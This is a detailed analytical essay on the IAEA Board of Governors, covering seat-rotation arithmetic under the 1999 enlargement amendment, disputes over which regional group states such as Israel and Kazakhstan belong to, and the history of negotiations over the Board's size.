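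Designated members don't need elected seats, so only the remaining states share them. Africa had 28 members in the tables. Morocco's proposal has the same distribution of seats as the one the General Conference adopted a week later. It would give Africa two designated seats, five elected seats and no share in a floating seat, so Africa's waiting time would be (28 − 2) ÷ 5 = 5.2.

The label "years" is misleading, however, because the formula gives the number of states per seat, and each state keeps its seat for two years. With 26 African states taking turns in five seats, a full rotation lasts 26 × 2 ÷ 5 = 10.4 years. An African state would spend one year in every 5.2 on the Board, but in two-year terms with more than eight years between them. In every area, the full rotation is twice the figure in the tables, so the tables still rank the areas correctly.

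Under the present rules, with the same 1999 membership, the formula gives Africa (28 − 1) ÷ 4⅓, or 6.2. A full rotation therefore takes about 12.5 years, compared with 10.4 under the amendment. The amendment would have lowered the result from 6.7 to 4.6 for Eastern Europe and from 6.4 to 4.4 for MESA, so these two areas gain most on this measure too. Western Europe's would have fallen from 5.0 to 4.3, and SEAP's from 4.2 to 3.5.

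The smaller Latin American states would gain a little if Argentina and Brazil were alternating in 1999 as they do now, even though the region's figure rises from 3.8 to 4.0 states per elected seat. The formula doesn't show this gain because it assumes that states with a claim to a designated seat never take an elected one. With Argentina and Brazil alternating, the other 18 states really had four elected seats among them, or 4.5 states per seat. With both countries designated, the 18 would share four and a half seats, or 4.0 states per seat. Something similar may be true of the Far East, where the figure also rises from 3.8 to 4.0 but the Republic of Korea would probably stop competing for elected seats.

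The formula also assumes that states take equal turns, so it is best read as a measure of crowding. That assumption is optimistic for the same reasons as at the UN, and more so once the bar on re-election disappears.

The crowding has worsened since the tables were drawn up: they covered 128 states, and the Agency now has about 180. Each additional African member adds 0.2 to Africa's figure under the amended text, or about five months to the full rotation. If Africa's membership had grown only in step with the Agency's, it would now be about 39, and a full rotation on the enlarged Board would take nearly 15 years, longer than an African state would have waited in 1999 without enlargement. Without the amendment, the same 39 states would need about 17 and a half years.

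### Would a larger Board have decided differently on Iran?

Iran is the current case under Article XII.C. The Board found Iran in noncompliance with its obligations on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the UN Security Council until September 2026, fifteen months later (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026; The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The Board needed a majority for each decision.

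Between those two decisions, in November 2025, the Board adopted another resolution on Iran, reportedly by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. The count is not from an official record, but it can be used as a test because the resolution needed the same simple majority as a finding of noncompliance.

Even if the Board had eight more members and all of them joined the three who voted against, the resolution would still pass, 19 to 11. Its opponents would need at least 19 votes to block it by a tie, so they would also have to persuade eight of the twelve abstainers to vote no.

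The eight new members would be unlikely to vote that way in any case. Nearly three of the eight seats would go to Eastern and Western Europe. EU members (Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia) hold all three of Eastern Europe's elected seats in 2026–27, and such states would probably vote with their Western neighbours. If three of the new members voted in favour and five against, the resolution would pass by 22 to 8.

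Enlargement would still remove a safety margin. Nineteen votes are an absolute majority on a Board of 35, so the resolution's supporters could have won even if every other member had voted no. On a Board of 43, an absolute majority is 22, so the same nineteen supporters would need some of the other members to abstain. A government that wanted to stop a finding would then have a reason to persuade abstainers to vote no, which it has little reason to do now.

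The outcome would also be different if the Board required a two-thirds majority, because nineteen votes out of thirty would be one too few to pass the resolution. Article VI.E lets the Board add, by a simple majority, to the few categories of questions that already need two-thirds.

Eight extra votes could matter most in deciding which questions need a two-thirds majority. If the three states that opposed the November 2025 resolution had first proposed requiring two-thirds for findings of noncompliance, and all twelve abstainers had supported them, the proposal would have failed on the present Board by 15 votes to 19. With eight more members on their side, it would have passed by 23 to 19, and the resolution would then have fallen short of two-thirds. This outcome is unlikely because every abstainer and every new member would have to side with the opponents. Still, it suggests that states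 worried about enlargement should consider the voting rule as well as the number of seats, because a simple majority of the Board can change the rule without amending the Statute.

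## Disputes over which group a state belongs to

Since the Statute does not say which states belong to each area, a group's current members decide in practice whether to admit another state. The same is true at the UN, where membership is "entirely in the hands of the groups themselves", according to the IAEA's *Composition of Regional Groups* (1996). A group's chair tells the UN Secretariat when the membership changes, and the Secretariat keeps an unpublished list for elections.

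When a group decides by consensus, a single member can keep an applicant out. Some governments object because they are in conflict with the applicant or do not recognise it. Others may not want another competitor for the same few seats. Governments rarely admit this motive, but the number of seats in each area gives a rough idea of how strong it is.

### Who has the last word at the IAEA

In September 1995 Israel asked the General Conference to adopt a list that assigned each member state to one of the eight areas. The list, which placed Israel in MESA, came from the IAEA's secretariat, which used it informally. Several Arab states and Iran objected. The Conference instead adopted resolution GC(39)/RES/22, which asked the Director General, Hans Blix, to study the implications.

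In this resolution, the Conference asked Blix to take account of the view that the groups have primary responsibility for deciding their own composition, and of the view that every state has the right to participate in a group. The two views conflict when every group turns down the same state, and the Conference did not say which should prevail. Supporters of the groups' control have still cited the resolution as an endorsement. A year later, for example, Pakistan's delegate told the Conference that it had "rightly asserted" the groups' primary responsibility.

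Blix concluded that the Board and the General Conference were jointly responsible for deciding which area a state belongs to, and that they should consider the preference of the area's members but could depart from it. He argued that Article VI makes sense only if every member state lies within some area, because a state outside all of them could never be elected. That would violate the sovereign equality of members, on which the Agency is based under Article IV.C. If the acknowledged members of each area decided alone, they could together exclude a state from every area.

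Blix's argument depends on the difference between an area and a group. The Statute mentions areas but not the groups that meet and nominate candidates, so a state could be in an area without belonging to its group. Blix had a precedent from 1961, when the Conference elected Viet Nam to a Far East seat. The area then had four acknowledged members, and two of them, China and the Philippines, said Viet Nam did not belong there.

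The Conference's election rules also leave room for such a candidate. A vote for a state outside the area is invalid, but the tellers who count the ballots report it as invalid only if the state is "manifestly" outside. By 1996 nobody had challenged a vote on this ground. In the 1979 election, North Korea won a Far East seat and also received a vote for SEAP.

Some areas are not purely geographical, so a state's location does not always determine its group. Blix described Latin America as an ethnic and linguistic category, and Eastern and Western Europe as partly political ones. In 1956 the Soviet Union stated for the record that it considered Greece Eastern European, but the Conference later elected both Greece and Türkiye to Western European seats.

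In UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Industrial Development Organization, the full membership, rather than the groups themselves, decides which group a state belongs to and whether it can move to another. The IAEA's member states could do the same, and Blix confirmed that the Board and the Conference had the authority to adopt a list.

The IAEA's General Conference tried to settle the matter in September 1996. The *Record of the Seventh Meeting* (1996) describes two rival draft resolutions. Israel wanted the Conference to accept Blix's report and confirm that Israel belonged to MESA, while Iran and its co-sponsors wanted it to declare that groups decide their own composition. The Conference adopted neither. Instead, delegates accepted a compromise statement that the Conference's President read out. The statement affirmed that sovereign equality requires every member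 state to be within an area, and it gave the Board's chairman a year to propose a place for each state.

The agreement did not end the dispute. According to the IAEA record of that meeting, Syria's delegate said immediately afterwards that the other countries in a group had to accept any newcomer, and he rejected the one-year deadline. Pakistan, Morocco and Sudan also defended the groups' control. The IAEA's *Composition of Regional Groups* (1997) records that the chairman proposed a complete list that year but reported that the Board could not agree on it. The Conference has therefore affirmed that every state belongs to a group but has never decided which one each state belongs to.

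### Cases at the United Nations

Israel's exclusion is the best-known case at the UN. Israel joined in 1949, but opposition from Arab states kept it out of the Asian group. According to UN Watch's *A Brief Arguing in Favor of Israel’s Admission into the Western European*, Israel's candidates could not in practice win election to many UN bodies without a group, and Israel had less say in decisions. UN Watch is an advocacy organisation, but the disadvantages it lists follow from how the groups share out seats.

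WEOG, the Western group, admitted Israel in stages. In May 2000 it granted Israel a temporary membership that applied only in New York, and Israel agreed not to stand for seats at first. The group extended the membership indefinitely in 2004, and its members in Geneva admitted Israel at the end of 2013. Membership let Israel stand for office without needing its neighbours' agreement. In 2016 the General Assembly elected Israel's ambassador to chair its legal committee. Israel also announced that it would run for a Security Council seat for 2019–2020, but withdrew in 2018, leaving Germany and Belgium unopposed.

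Türkiye belongs to two groups, WEOG for elections and the Asian group for other purposes. This causes little trouble, presumably because Türkiye does not compete for Asian seats.

Cyprus is in the Asian group at the UN, but the IAEA secretariat's list placed it in Western Europe. In October 1995 Türkiye, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, asked the IAEA to move Cyprus to the Middle East and South Asia (MESA), citing its membership of the UN's Asian group and of the Non-Aligned Movement. The request arose from the dispute between Türkiye and Cyprus and had little to do with how the IAEA's areas were drawn.

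The United States has chosen not to join a regional group at the UN. This disadvantages it less than it would most states, because it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and can stand for seats on other UN bodies as a Western candidate. The question of which group it belongs to does not arise at the IAEA, where the United States and Canada have an area to themselves.

Kiribati, a small Pacific state that joined the UN in 1999, belonged to no group for more than a decade. Hostility does not seem to have been the reason. Kiribati had no mission in New York until 2013, so it had little opportunity to take part in a group's work. It has since joined a group. The five groups now have 192 members between them, and the United States is the only UN member that belongs to none.

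New states may also have no group because nobody has yet settled where they belong. The IAEA secretariat's 1995 list left Estonia and Slovenia unassigned "pending further discussions in New York". Both later held the Eastern European seat on the UN Security Council.

### Israel and the MESA group

Israel was a founding member of the IAEA in 1957 and has never sat on the Board. In a February 1996 position paper to Blix, which the IAEA attached to his report, Israel argued that the areas were geographical and that everyone already treated it as part of the Middle East. The IAEA's 1989 study of safeguards in the Middle East and an Arab League draft treaty for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction had both included Israel in the region. Israel complained that its neighbours counted it as Middle Eastern when they wanted to condemn it but as an outsider when it claimed the rights of membership.

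The opposing delegations did not dispute Israel's geographical location. Syria argued that a country's location differed from its political identity. Algeria pointed out that Israel belonged to European groups in other organisations, and asked why the IAEA should not count it as Western European. Iran's delegate said that states had to agree on what counted as normal relations before they could cooperate, and described Israel's nuclear capability as a threat to the region.

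Morocco made the most careful case for the group. Its delegate said that states seek to join a regional group to take part in regional projects, have a political forum and gain a seat on the Board. He accepted that every IAEA member had a right to seek a Board seat, but said this did not entitle a country to impose itself on a group. He said Israel would be welcome once the peace process had produced results.

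This is reasonable for a forum in which governments prepare common positions, since few would want an adversary present. But the same group nominates candidates for the Board, so a state excluded from its discussions also loses its route to a seat. Blix's distinction suggests that the Conference could recognise Israel as eligible for a MESA seat without requiring the group to admit it to meetings. Israel could then stand for election, though it would have to win without the group's support.

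The demand for good relations within a group is also hard to apply consistently. On the evening when delegates made it, the Conference adopted a resolution urging Iraq to cooperate with the Agency's inspectors. One of the sponsors was Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded six years earlier, and the secretariat's list placed both countries in MESA. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, were also in MESA. Neither has joined the NPT, so Israel's absence from the treaty cannot by itself explain its exclusion. The group's existing members may well have too much trouble already, but that is a political argument, and the Statute contains no such test.

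Israel's place was also a main subject of the 1999 bargaining over paragraph K. Israel still has no IAEA group. The most recent suggestion came from Algeria, which proposed in 1995 that Israel join Western Europe.

### South Africa's lost seat

South Africa lost its place on the Board because of apartheid. It had held the designated seat for its area since 1957, but in June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead. Nuclear technology cannot explain the change, because South Africa was a major uranium producer and was developing its own enrichment method, while Egypt had one small research reactor. In 1979 the General Conference, meeting in New Delhi, rejected the South African delegation's credentials.

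The African Group also refused to admit South Africa during apartheid. The group admitted the country after apartheid ended, and by September 1996 it was chairing the group in Vienna. South Africa now holds a designated seat again.

Morocco's delegate called this "a fine example for Israel to follow". The comparison is imperfect because South Africa could meet the main condition itself by abolishing apartheid, whereas Israel needs its neighbours' agreement to conclude a peace. Some of those neighbours also belong to the group that keeps it out.

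The 1977 decision is also relevant to the European Union's complaint about Russia's designated seat, because it set a precedent for a Board majority to remove a designated member without amending the Statute.

### The seventeen states without a group

In August 2023 the IAEA circulated, at Kazakhstan's request, the first official list of "arealess" states, those that belong to none of the agency's regional groups. The list named 17 states: Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Fiji, Israel, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Nepal, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tajikistan, Tonga, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Vanuatu.

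Of the 17 states without a group, 14 joined the IAEA after 2000 and two, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, joined in the 1990s, according to the agency's published membership dates (IAEA, 2023). Israel is the only founding member among them, so its long conflict with its neighbours does little to explain why the other 16 had no group.

One likely reason is that the present areas date from the amendment approved in 1970, when the Central Asian states were still part of the Soviet Union and several Pacific states were not yet independent. At the UN, these countries all belong to the Asia-Pacific Group. The IAEA divides that part of the world among MESA, SEAP and the Far East, and none of those names includes Central Asia, so each group can plausibly argue that a Central Asian applicant belongs in another.

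Kazakhstan's experience fits this explanation. The secretariat listed it in MESA in 1995, yet according to a 2023 Bloomberg report relayed by The Astana Times, the country had tried and failed to join the groups for Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

Legally, a member state that belongs to no area can do most of what other members can. It can vote in the General Conference, including in Board elections and on amendments, propose agenda items and resolutions, and observe the Board's meetings. It also receives technical assistance, as Syria's delegate pointed out in 1995 when he argued that Israel did not need a group.

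It is less clear whether a state that no group has admitted can be elected to the Board. Mayhew describes such states as ineligible until a group admits them. This describes the practice accurately, but Blix's report suggests that the law is different. If every member state lies within an area, each can be a candidate for that area, and the Conference can elect it despite the group's objections. Viet Nam's election in 1961 supports this reading, although the case is old and the Conference has rarely had reason to test the question.

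Lacking a group affects more than a state's chance of nomination to the Board. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025) reports that states without a group cannot nominate candidates for leading posts in the Conference and the Board, take a full part in important committees or join the regional consultations that precede major decisions. The consultations may matter most from year to year, because even a state in a group might wait a decade for a Board seat.

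Belonging to a group does not guarantee a seat. Morocco's delegate noted in 1996 that 36 countries had never served on the Board, including nine that had been IAEA members since 1957. But a state in a group can at least argue for its turn, while a state without a group has nowhere to make that case. Its complaint therefore differs from the older one that Africa or the Middle East and South Asia has too few seats.

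### Kazakhstan's campaign

Kazakhstan had more reason than most states to want a seat, and more influence to press for one. It produces about two-fifths of the world's uranium, and it gave up the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had left on its territory. In 2021 its delegate told the General Conference's Committee of the Whole that the country had been trying to join a group for 30 years. This was an exaggeration, since Kazakhstan joined the Agency only in 1994, and its government says the negotiations that eventually succeeded began in 2009. Still, Morocco had named Kazakhstan in 1996 among several countries in the same position as Israel.

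From 2022, Kazakhstan had the issue placed on the agendas of the Board and the Conference under the title "Restoration of the Sovereign Equality of Member States in the IAEA". This title presented as a matter of principle for all members what could otherwise have looked like a dispute between Kazakhstan and its neighbours. It also let Kazakhstan seek support from states that had no say over its admission.

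On 29 September 2023 the Conference adopted Kazakhstan's resolution, GC(67)/RES/15, by 99 votes to 2 with 16 abstentions. *Kazakhstan is pursuing sovereign equality of Member States in the IAEA* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2023) reports 56 co-sponsors, including China, Japan, the United States and all the EU countries. About 60 of the Agency's 178 members did not vote.

The Conference encouraged the groups to show "appropriate flexibility" about admitting new members, but the text, reprinted in the IAEA's *Provisional agenda* (2024), does not oblige any group to act. The Conference also called on all states to accept the 1999 amendment and welcomed a new Group of Friends of Arealess States, which was to look for places for the 17 arealess states and help develop the complete list of states by area that the amendment requires.

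Slovenia was the first chair of the Group of Friends. Kazinform's *Kazakhstan actively promotes restoration of sovereign equality of IAEA member states* reports that the heads of the American and Russian missions attended the group's second meeting. Under Slovenia, the group produced a paper proposing an area for each of the 17 states. It put Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan in Eastern Europe and Israel in Western Europe, and divided the others among the three Asian areas.

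Argentina took over the chair and suggested a temporary penalty in November 2024. A regional group that had left an application unanswered would give up its nomination for one elected seat, on one occasion, so that a state belonging to no group could fill it. The group would not have to admit the applicant. The groups facing this penalty had little reason to agree to it, and one that did could presumably avoid it by rejecting the application. Mayhew reports that neither proposal won much support.

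Support in principle did not commit a group to admitting any state. In *Statement by H.E. KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Kaifu (2024) said Japan supported arealess states that wanted to join "the appropriate regional groups" and promised further talks with group members. Japan belongs to the Far East group, which Kazakhstan wanted to join, but Kaifu did not say that this was the appropriate group.

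Just before the General Conference of September 2025, Kazakhstan announced that it would stand for a Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it apparently was. Some delegations feared that the contest would disrupt the session. If Kazakhstan had gone ahead, someone could have challenged the votes cast for it, and the Conference might then have had to decide whether Kazakhstan was manifestly outside the Far East. The Far East group could have lost both the seat and its control over which states belonged to the area.

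Diplomats negotiated a deal, partly on the floor of the plenary hall. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group under a silence procedure, unless a member objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate decision on its own application, possibly so that any government that wanted to block it would have to identify itself. On 21 November 2025 the Board heard that Kazakhstan had become the group's eighth member.

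Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia and Nepal, which had also belonged to no area, had joined groups since 2023. The Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan's Efforts to Promote the Principle of Sovereign Equality* credits the 2023 resolution for these four admissions and Kazakhstan's own. The resolution probably helped, but the four were also relatively easy cases. The secretariat had already listed Cambodia in the Far East in 1995, before Cambodia left the Agency and later rejoined, and the other three fit the names of MESA or SEAP without much argument. Kazakhstan was a harder case, and despite two years of encouragement it was admitted only after it threatened to run for election.

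Kyrgyzstan is not among the five, although the deal covered it, and no group in Vienna will nominate it to the Board. In January 2027 it will begin a two-year term on the UN Security Council, where it will be able to vote on what to do about Iran, which the Board reported to the Council in September 2026.

### What a newcomer costs the group

Twelve states still had no group in September 2026. The table shows where the Group of Friends' paper would put them, and how much longer each group's current members would wait for a seat if they admitted one new member. An elected term lasts two years, so each new member lengthens a full rotation by two years divided by the group's number of elected seats, including its share of floating seats.

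| Area | States still without a group | Elected seats now | Years added per newcomer now | Years added under the 1999 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAP | Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga, Vanuatu | 1⅔ | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Far East | Kyrgyzstan, Laos | 1⅓ | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| MESA | Tajikistan, Turkmenistan | 2⅔ | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Eastern Europe | Uzbekistan | 3 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Western Europe | Israel | 4 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

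Eight of the twelve would go to SEAP and the Far East, the two areas where a newcomer adds most to the wait for a seat. The Far East has already accepted a considerably longer wait. Before Cambodia and Kazakhstan joined, the group had four members without designated seats, and a full rotation would have taken six years. It now takes nine, and would take twelve if Kyrgyzstan and Laos joined.

SEAP has even more to lose from new members. If the group consists of the eight states on the 1995 list plus Brunei, a full rotation takes a little under ten years. Admitting all six Pacific islands would extend it to almost seventeen. These figures assume that every member wants its turn. Some of the islands may not, because a very small government can hardly spare the diplomats and technical staff that a Board seat requires. In that case, admitting them would lengthen the rotation by less than the table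 shows.

A group could also offer membership without an immediate claim to a seat, as WEOG did with Israel in 2000. This would let the islands into regional consultations and give the older members time to adjust. It might be a useful first step for a state that is now shut out entirely, but it would not satisfy sovereign equality if the restriction became permanent.

Competition for Board seats does much less to explain why Israel has not been admitted to a group. Admitting it would make Western European members wait only six months longer for a seat, and MESA members nine months longer. The main obstacle is therefore political, and adding Board seats would do little to remove it.

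The 1999 amendment would make matters worse for the Far East. The area would lose its share of a floating seat, so each new member would add two years to the rotation instead of one and a half. Paragraph K also requires every member state to be assigned to an area before the amendment takes effect, so the Far East may have to take in more states just as its elected seats become scarcer.

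## How the 1999 enlargement was negotiated

The 1999 agreement took 22 years to reach, far longer than any of the three enlargements that have taken effect. In the first two, the states that wanted seats had something to offer the others. The third gave China a seat, and no other state had to give anything up for it.

### The three enlargements that took effect

African and Middle Eastern states pressed for the first enlargement because they thought other governments had broken a promise. The first Board had ten elected members, seven chosen by area and three in floating seats that belonged to no area. South Africa's delegate, whom Mayhew quotes from the Board's records, said the drafters of the Statute had agreed to give one floating seat to Africa and the Middle East, then a single area, and two to Latin America. This was never written down, and not every government felt bound by it. In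 1957 the General Conference gave Latin America its two seats but elected Türkiye to the third instead of Morocco.

In 1961 the Board considered several remedies. South Africa proposed two more elected seats. Argentina feared that Latin America would lose its floating seats and proposed adding a designated seat for each of the two areas instead. The Soviet Union wanted to rebuild the whole Board, with a third of the seats each for socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. The successful text, from Iraq and Mexico, added two elected seats and guaranteed three to each of the competing areas. Argentina was the only Board member to oppose it, although Canada said it would vote in favour "without enthusiasm". The amendment entered into force about sixteen months after its approval.

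The second enlargement followed the NPT, which gave the Agency many more states to inspect. A conference of states without nuclear weapons asked for more developing countries on the Board. By February 1970 the committee reviewing Article VI had eight proposals, and the Board eventually sent five to the General Conference without recommending any. The General Conference adopted a text based on an Italian proposal.

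Both rich and poor countries stood to gain from that text. It raised the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine, which made room for West Germany and Italy, and abolished three seats reserved for producers of source materials and a supplier of technical assistance. It also added ten elected seats and gave four of them to Africa, which became an area of its own. Poland objected to two more permanent seats for Western Europe, and the Soviet bloc preferred a Board of 31. The amendment still entered into force after two years and eight months.

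China's seat in 1984 required no such exchange, although the amendment took even longer. The new seat did influence the argument over elected seats. Canada questioned whether it was proper to reopen that subject just after the Board had agreed to a new designated seat. Pakistan thought the time had come for a much bigger increase.

### Africa and MESA ask for five seats

The demand that led to the 1999 amendment began in 1977, when Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed three more elected seats for Africa and two for MESA. Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but only 15 per cent of the Board's seats. MESA had 15 per cent of the members and 10 per cent of the seats. Pakistan calculated that states in these two areas waited an average of more than nine years between terms, compared with less than six elsewhere.

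The same proposal would have ended the bar on immediate re-election. The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, argued that no other international organisation had such a rule. This was wrong, because the UN Charter has one for elected members of the Security Council.

The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently. The United States argued that technical advancement and financial support for the Agency should count alongside geography. Bangladesh's delegate replied that the Americans "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". Niger's delegate pointed out that the two areas included the main producers of uranium, which gave them a strong claim even on technical grounds.

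In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request to one seat for each area, but they could not get agreement. Senegal pointed out that the Conference had approved the 1970 amendment by a vote, so unanimity was not necessary, but the sponsors did not force a vote. Africa and MESA together had fewer than two-fifths of the members, and they would have needed two-thirds of the votes for approval and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. For the next three years the Conference only asked for more consultations.

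In 1982 Spain proposed tying the size of the Board to the number of member states, so that it would grow automatically as states joined. Each area's seats would equal its number of members divided by an agreed factor, and the designated seats would go to the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity. By 1985 Spain had replaced this plan with one for a fixed Board of 44. In 1986 Italy and three other Western European states proposed distributing the 44 seats differently, with seven designated members from Western Europe instead of four. Other areas had taken the original request from Africa and MESA as an opportunity to ask for seats too.

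Belgium supported the Spanish plan partly because the plan preserved the "blocking third", its delegate's term for enough votes to stop a Board decision that needs a two-thirds majority. The delegate thought no proposal could succeed without this safeguard. The United States objected to a 44-member Board for other reasons, including higher costs and the difficulty of reaching consensus.

A working group then compared six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, by financial contribution and by number of member states. In 1988 it concluded that the comparison showed the "futility of adopting any single factor". The only practical result of its work was that the Board opened two of its committees to non-members, which it could do without amending the Statute.

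Pakistan had warned in 1981 that further delay would end in a Board of "more than 40 seats", and the enlargement agreed in 1999 provided for 43. Governments that had refused two extra seats in 1978 now agreed to eight. Africa and MESA were to gain an average of three and two-thirds of these between them, less than they had asked for in 1977. The other four and a third were to go to areas that had not made the original complaint.

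### Canada and Japan propose six

According to IAEA records from June 1997, the General Conference asked the Board in 1996 to negotiate to a timetable. Three separate sets of talks were already under way, on the number of seats, the criteria for designated members and which states belonged to which area. In April 1997 the Board's Canadian chairman, Peter Walker, proposed to settle all three as "a carefully balanced package" that would take effect together or not at all.

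Canada formally submitted the part about seats, which would have added four designated seats and two elected ones, for a total of 41, and dropped the worldwide ranking of the most advanced states. Sudan, on behalf of the African Group, and Morocco each submitted an alternative. The Conference welcomed all three proposals that autumn without choosing among them.

In June 1998, Japan submitted a new text that kept the six extra seats but left the list of states by area for later. According to the IAEA's records of the Board's debate that September, the Japanese delegate said a smaller increase would be better for the Board's effectiveness and six had the best chance of consensus. The African Group wanted seven, because it was the largest group and Japan's text gave it only one designated seat. The European Union saw no need for any enlargement but would accept up to six.

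The disagreement over size was therefore about whether Africa should get a second designated seat. The Republic of Korea's delegate, Ban Ki-moon, who later became UN Secretary-General, said he saw no special significance in either number and that there would be no solution if every group kept putting its own interests first. The Conference again sent the matter back to the Board.

The same debate helps explain why the amendment omits the bar on immediate re-election. Morocco's delegate noticed that Japan had left it out and proposed restoring it, since most governments seemed to want to keep it. The Board's chairman had no objection, but the bar was not restored.

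### What each group wanted in September 1999

The Board, chaired by Miroslav Gregorič of Slovenia, met from 21 to 24 September 1999, just before the General Conference. The table gives the main positions at the start of the week, taken from the IAEA's records of the first three days and from letters in the Board's report.

| Group or state | Extra seats | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| European Union and eight associated states | Preferably none, at most six | Only as part of a package |
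| Russia | At most six | A compact Board works better |
| Canada | Ideally two or three, but would accept six | Room for states with large nuclear power programmes that were often off the Board |
| Japan | Six, but would join a consensus on seven or eight | Wanted the issue settled |
| SEAP | Six | More only if SEAP also benefited |
| China | Seven | Better representation of developing countries |
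| African Group | At least seven | Under-representation |
| Arab states | At least seven | Their condition for accepting paragraph K |
| MESA | Eight | Under-representation |
| Philippines | Eight | At least one elected seat for every area |
| GRULAC | No fixed number | No fall in Latin America's relative representation |

The United States delegate called the existing Board "a paradigm of democracy and justice" and said that his country would accept enlargement only as a reluctant compromise. One of its stated aims was "to obtain justice for one particular Member State", clearly meaning Israel. Syria and Iraq wanted the larger Board but objected to any link between enlargement and the question of which states belonged to which area.

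GRULAC's condition was harder to meet than it may have sounded. To keep its share, Latin America would have needed about seven seats on a Board of 41, or more than seven on a Board of 43. Yet GRULAC asked for only two-thirds of an extra seat if the Board grew by six or seven. If it grew by eight, GRULAC wanted at least one more seat for every area except North America. Giving under-represented areas a larger share of the Board meant reducing the share of others, so not every group could get what it asked for.

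### Four drafts

The negotiations produced four drafts. Gregorič's draft kept Japan's distribution of 41 seats, while those of Pakistan, Slovakia and Morocco each had 43. The first printing of the Board's report mistakenly included a 43-seat text under the chairman's name, and the IAEA replaced it with the correct text on 27 September. The table shows each area's average number of seats, including its shares of floating seats. These figures are recalculated from the drafts because the scanned tables in the IAEA's records of 24 September are damaged.

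| Area | Chairman | Pakistan | Slovakia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America | 6⅓ | 6⅔ | 6⅓ | 6½ |
| Western Europe | 8⅓ | 8⅔ | 8⅔ | 8⅔ |
| Eastern Europe | 5⅔ | 6 | 6⅓ | 6⅙ |
| Africa | 6⅔ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| MESA | 5⅓ | 5⅔ | 5⅔ | 5⅔ |
| SEAP | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Far East | 3⅔ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

On 22 September, Pakistan proposed changes that would give Africa its second designated seat, the Far East a regular elected seat and Eastern Europe a fourth elected seat. Latin America, Western Europe and MESA would share two floating seats. Australia, speaking on behalf of SEAP, pointed out that the region gained nothing from the two additional seats.

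The next day Slovakia proposed that Eastern Europe replace Latin America in sharing one of those floating seats. Slovakia had supported the EU's limit of six for two years, but it thought that Eastern Europe was badly under-represented. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia supported the change, although all five had been associated with the EU's statement two days earlier. Hungary argued that the number of states in the area had grown substantially and that the amount of nuclear power they generated should also count.

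GRULAC first complained that Pakistan's draft gave Latin America too little. Later on 23 September it said it could accept the draft as a compromise, but it still rejected Slovakia's change. The remaining dispute was over a third of one floating seat, equal to one two-year term every six years, which Pakistan's text gave to Latin America and Slovakia's gave to Eastern Europe.

On the morning of 24 September Morocco's delegate, Benmoussa, proposed splitting that third in half, giving each area a sixth. A sixth of a seat is awkward to schedule, because an area would hold it for only two years in twelve. His draft avoided this by turning Eastern Europe's fourth regular seat into a floating one. Eastern Europe, Western Europe and MESA would share two seats, and Latin America and Eastern Europe would share another. Eastern Europe's share of these would be two-thirds of a seat plus half a seat,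 or one and a sixth.

Latin America would have half a floating seat instead of the two-thirds that GRULAC had accepted the day before. The area would lose a single two-year term over twelve years. Ecuador, speaking for GRULAC, complained that Morocco had not consulted the group.

### Who gained from the last two seats

By holding out for eight seats instead of six, the groups obtained larger shares in Morocco's draft than in the chairman's. Eastern Europe gained half a seat, Latin America a sixth, and Western Europe, Africa, MESA and the Far East a third each. Europe as a whole therefore gained more from the two extra seats, which the EU had resisted, than Africa and MESA did together.

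By one measure, the larger Board in Morocco's draft was worse for most African states than the chairman's draft, because they would have waited longer for an elected seat. The chairman's draft gave Africa one designated seat and an average of five and two-thirds elected ones, so the other 27 African members, serving two-year terms, would have completed a full rotation in 27 × 2 ÷ 5⅔, or about 9.5 years. Morocco's draft gave Africa a second designated seat but only five elected ones, so a full rotation of the remaining 26 members would have taken 26 × 2 ÷ 5, or 10.4 years. The second designated seat would benefit whichever state held it. More of Africa would benefit if several states took turns in it, but the amendment doesn't require this.

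Africa was the only area where the wait would have been longer than under the chairman's draft. In the Far East the wait would have fallen from twelve years to eight, because Japan's distribution left the area only two-thirds of an elected seat. This supports the Philippines' complaint that every area should have at least one.

### The deadlock of 24 September

When the Board met again that afternoon, Gregorič said the Board only needed to agree on how six areas would share one floating seat. None of the four drafts contains such a seat, so the idea presumably came from private talks. South Africa's delegate said it would be a pity to become stuck "over one sixth of a seat", but Australia's said no group was offering to give up its sixth.

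Members had not agreed on the number of additional seats either. Jordan thought there was a clear consensus on eight, but the EU still wanted no more than six and said it could accept more only under very specific conditions. The United States would consider a particular proposal with eight seats but refused to accept that number in principle before knowing who would receive them.

After a break of almost an hour, the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, tried to record an "initial agreement" on eight seats, distributed as Morocco had proposed. He understood that "nothing was agreed until everything was agreed", so the General Conference would still have to confirm it. The African Group supported him and the EU welcomed his suggestion, but GRULAC refused. Finland, speaking for the EU, then suggested that the Board return to the proposal for six seats.

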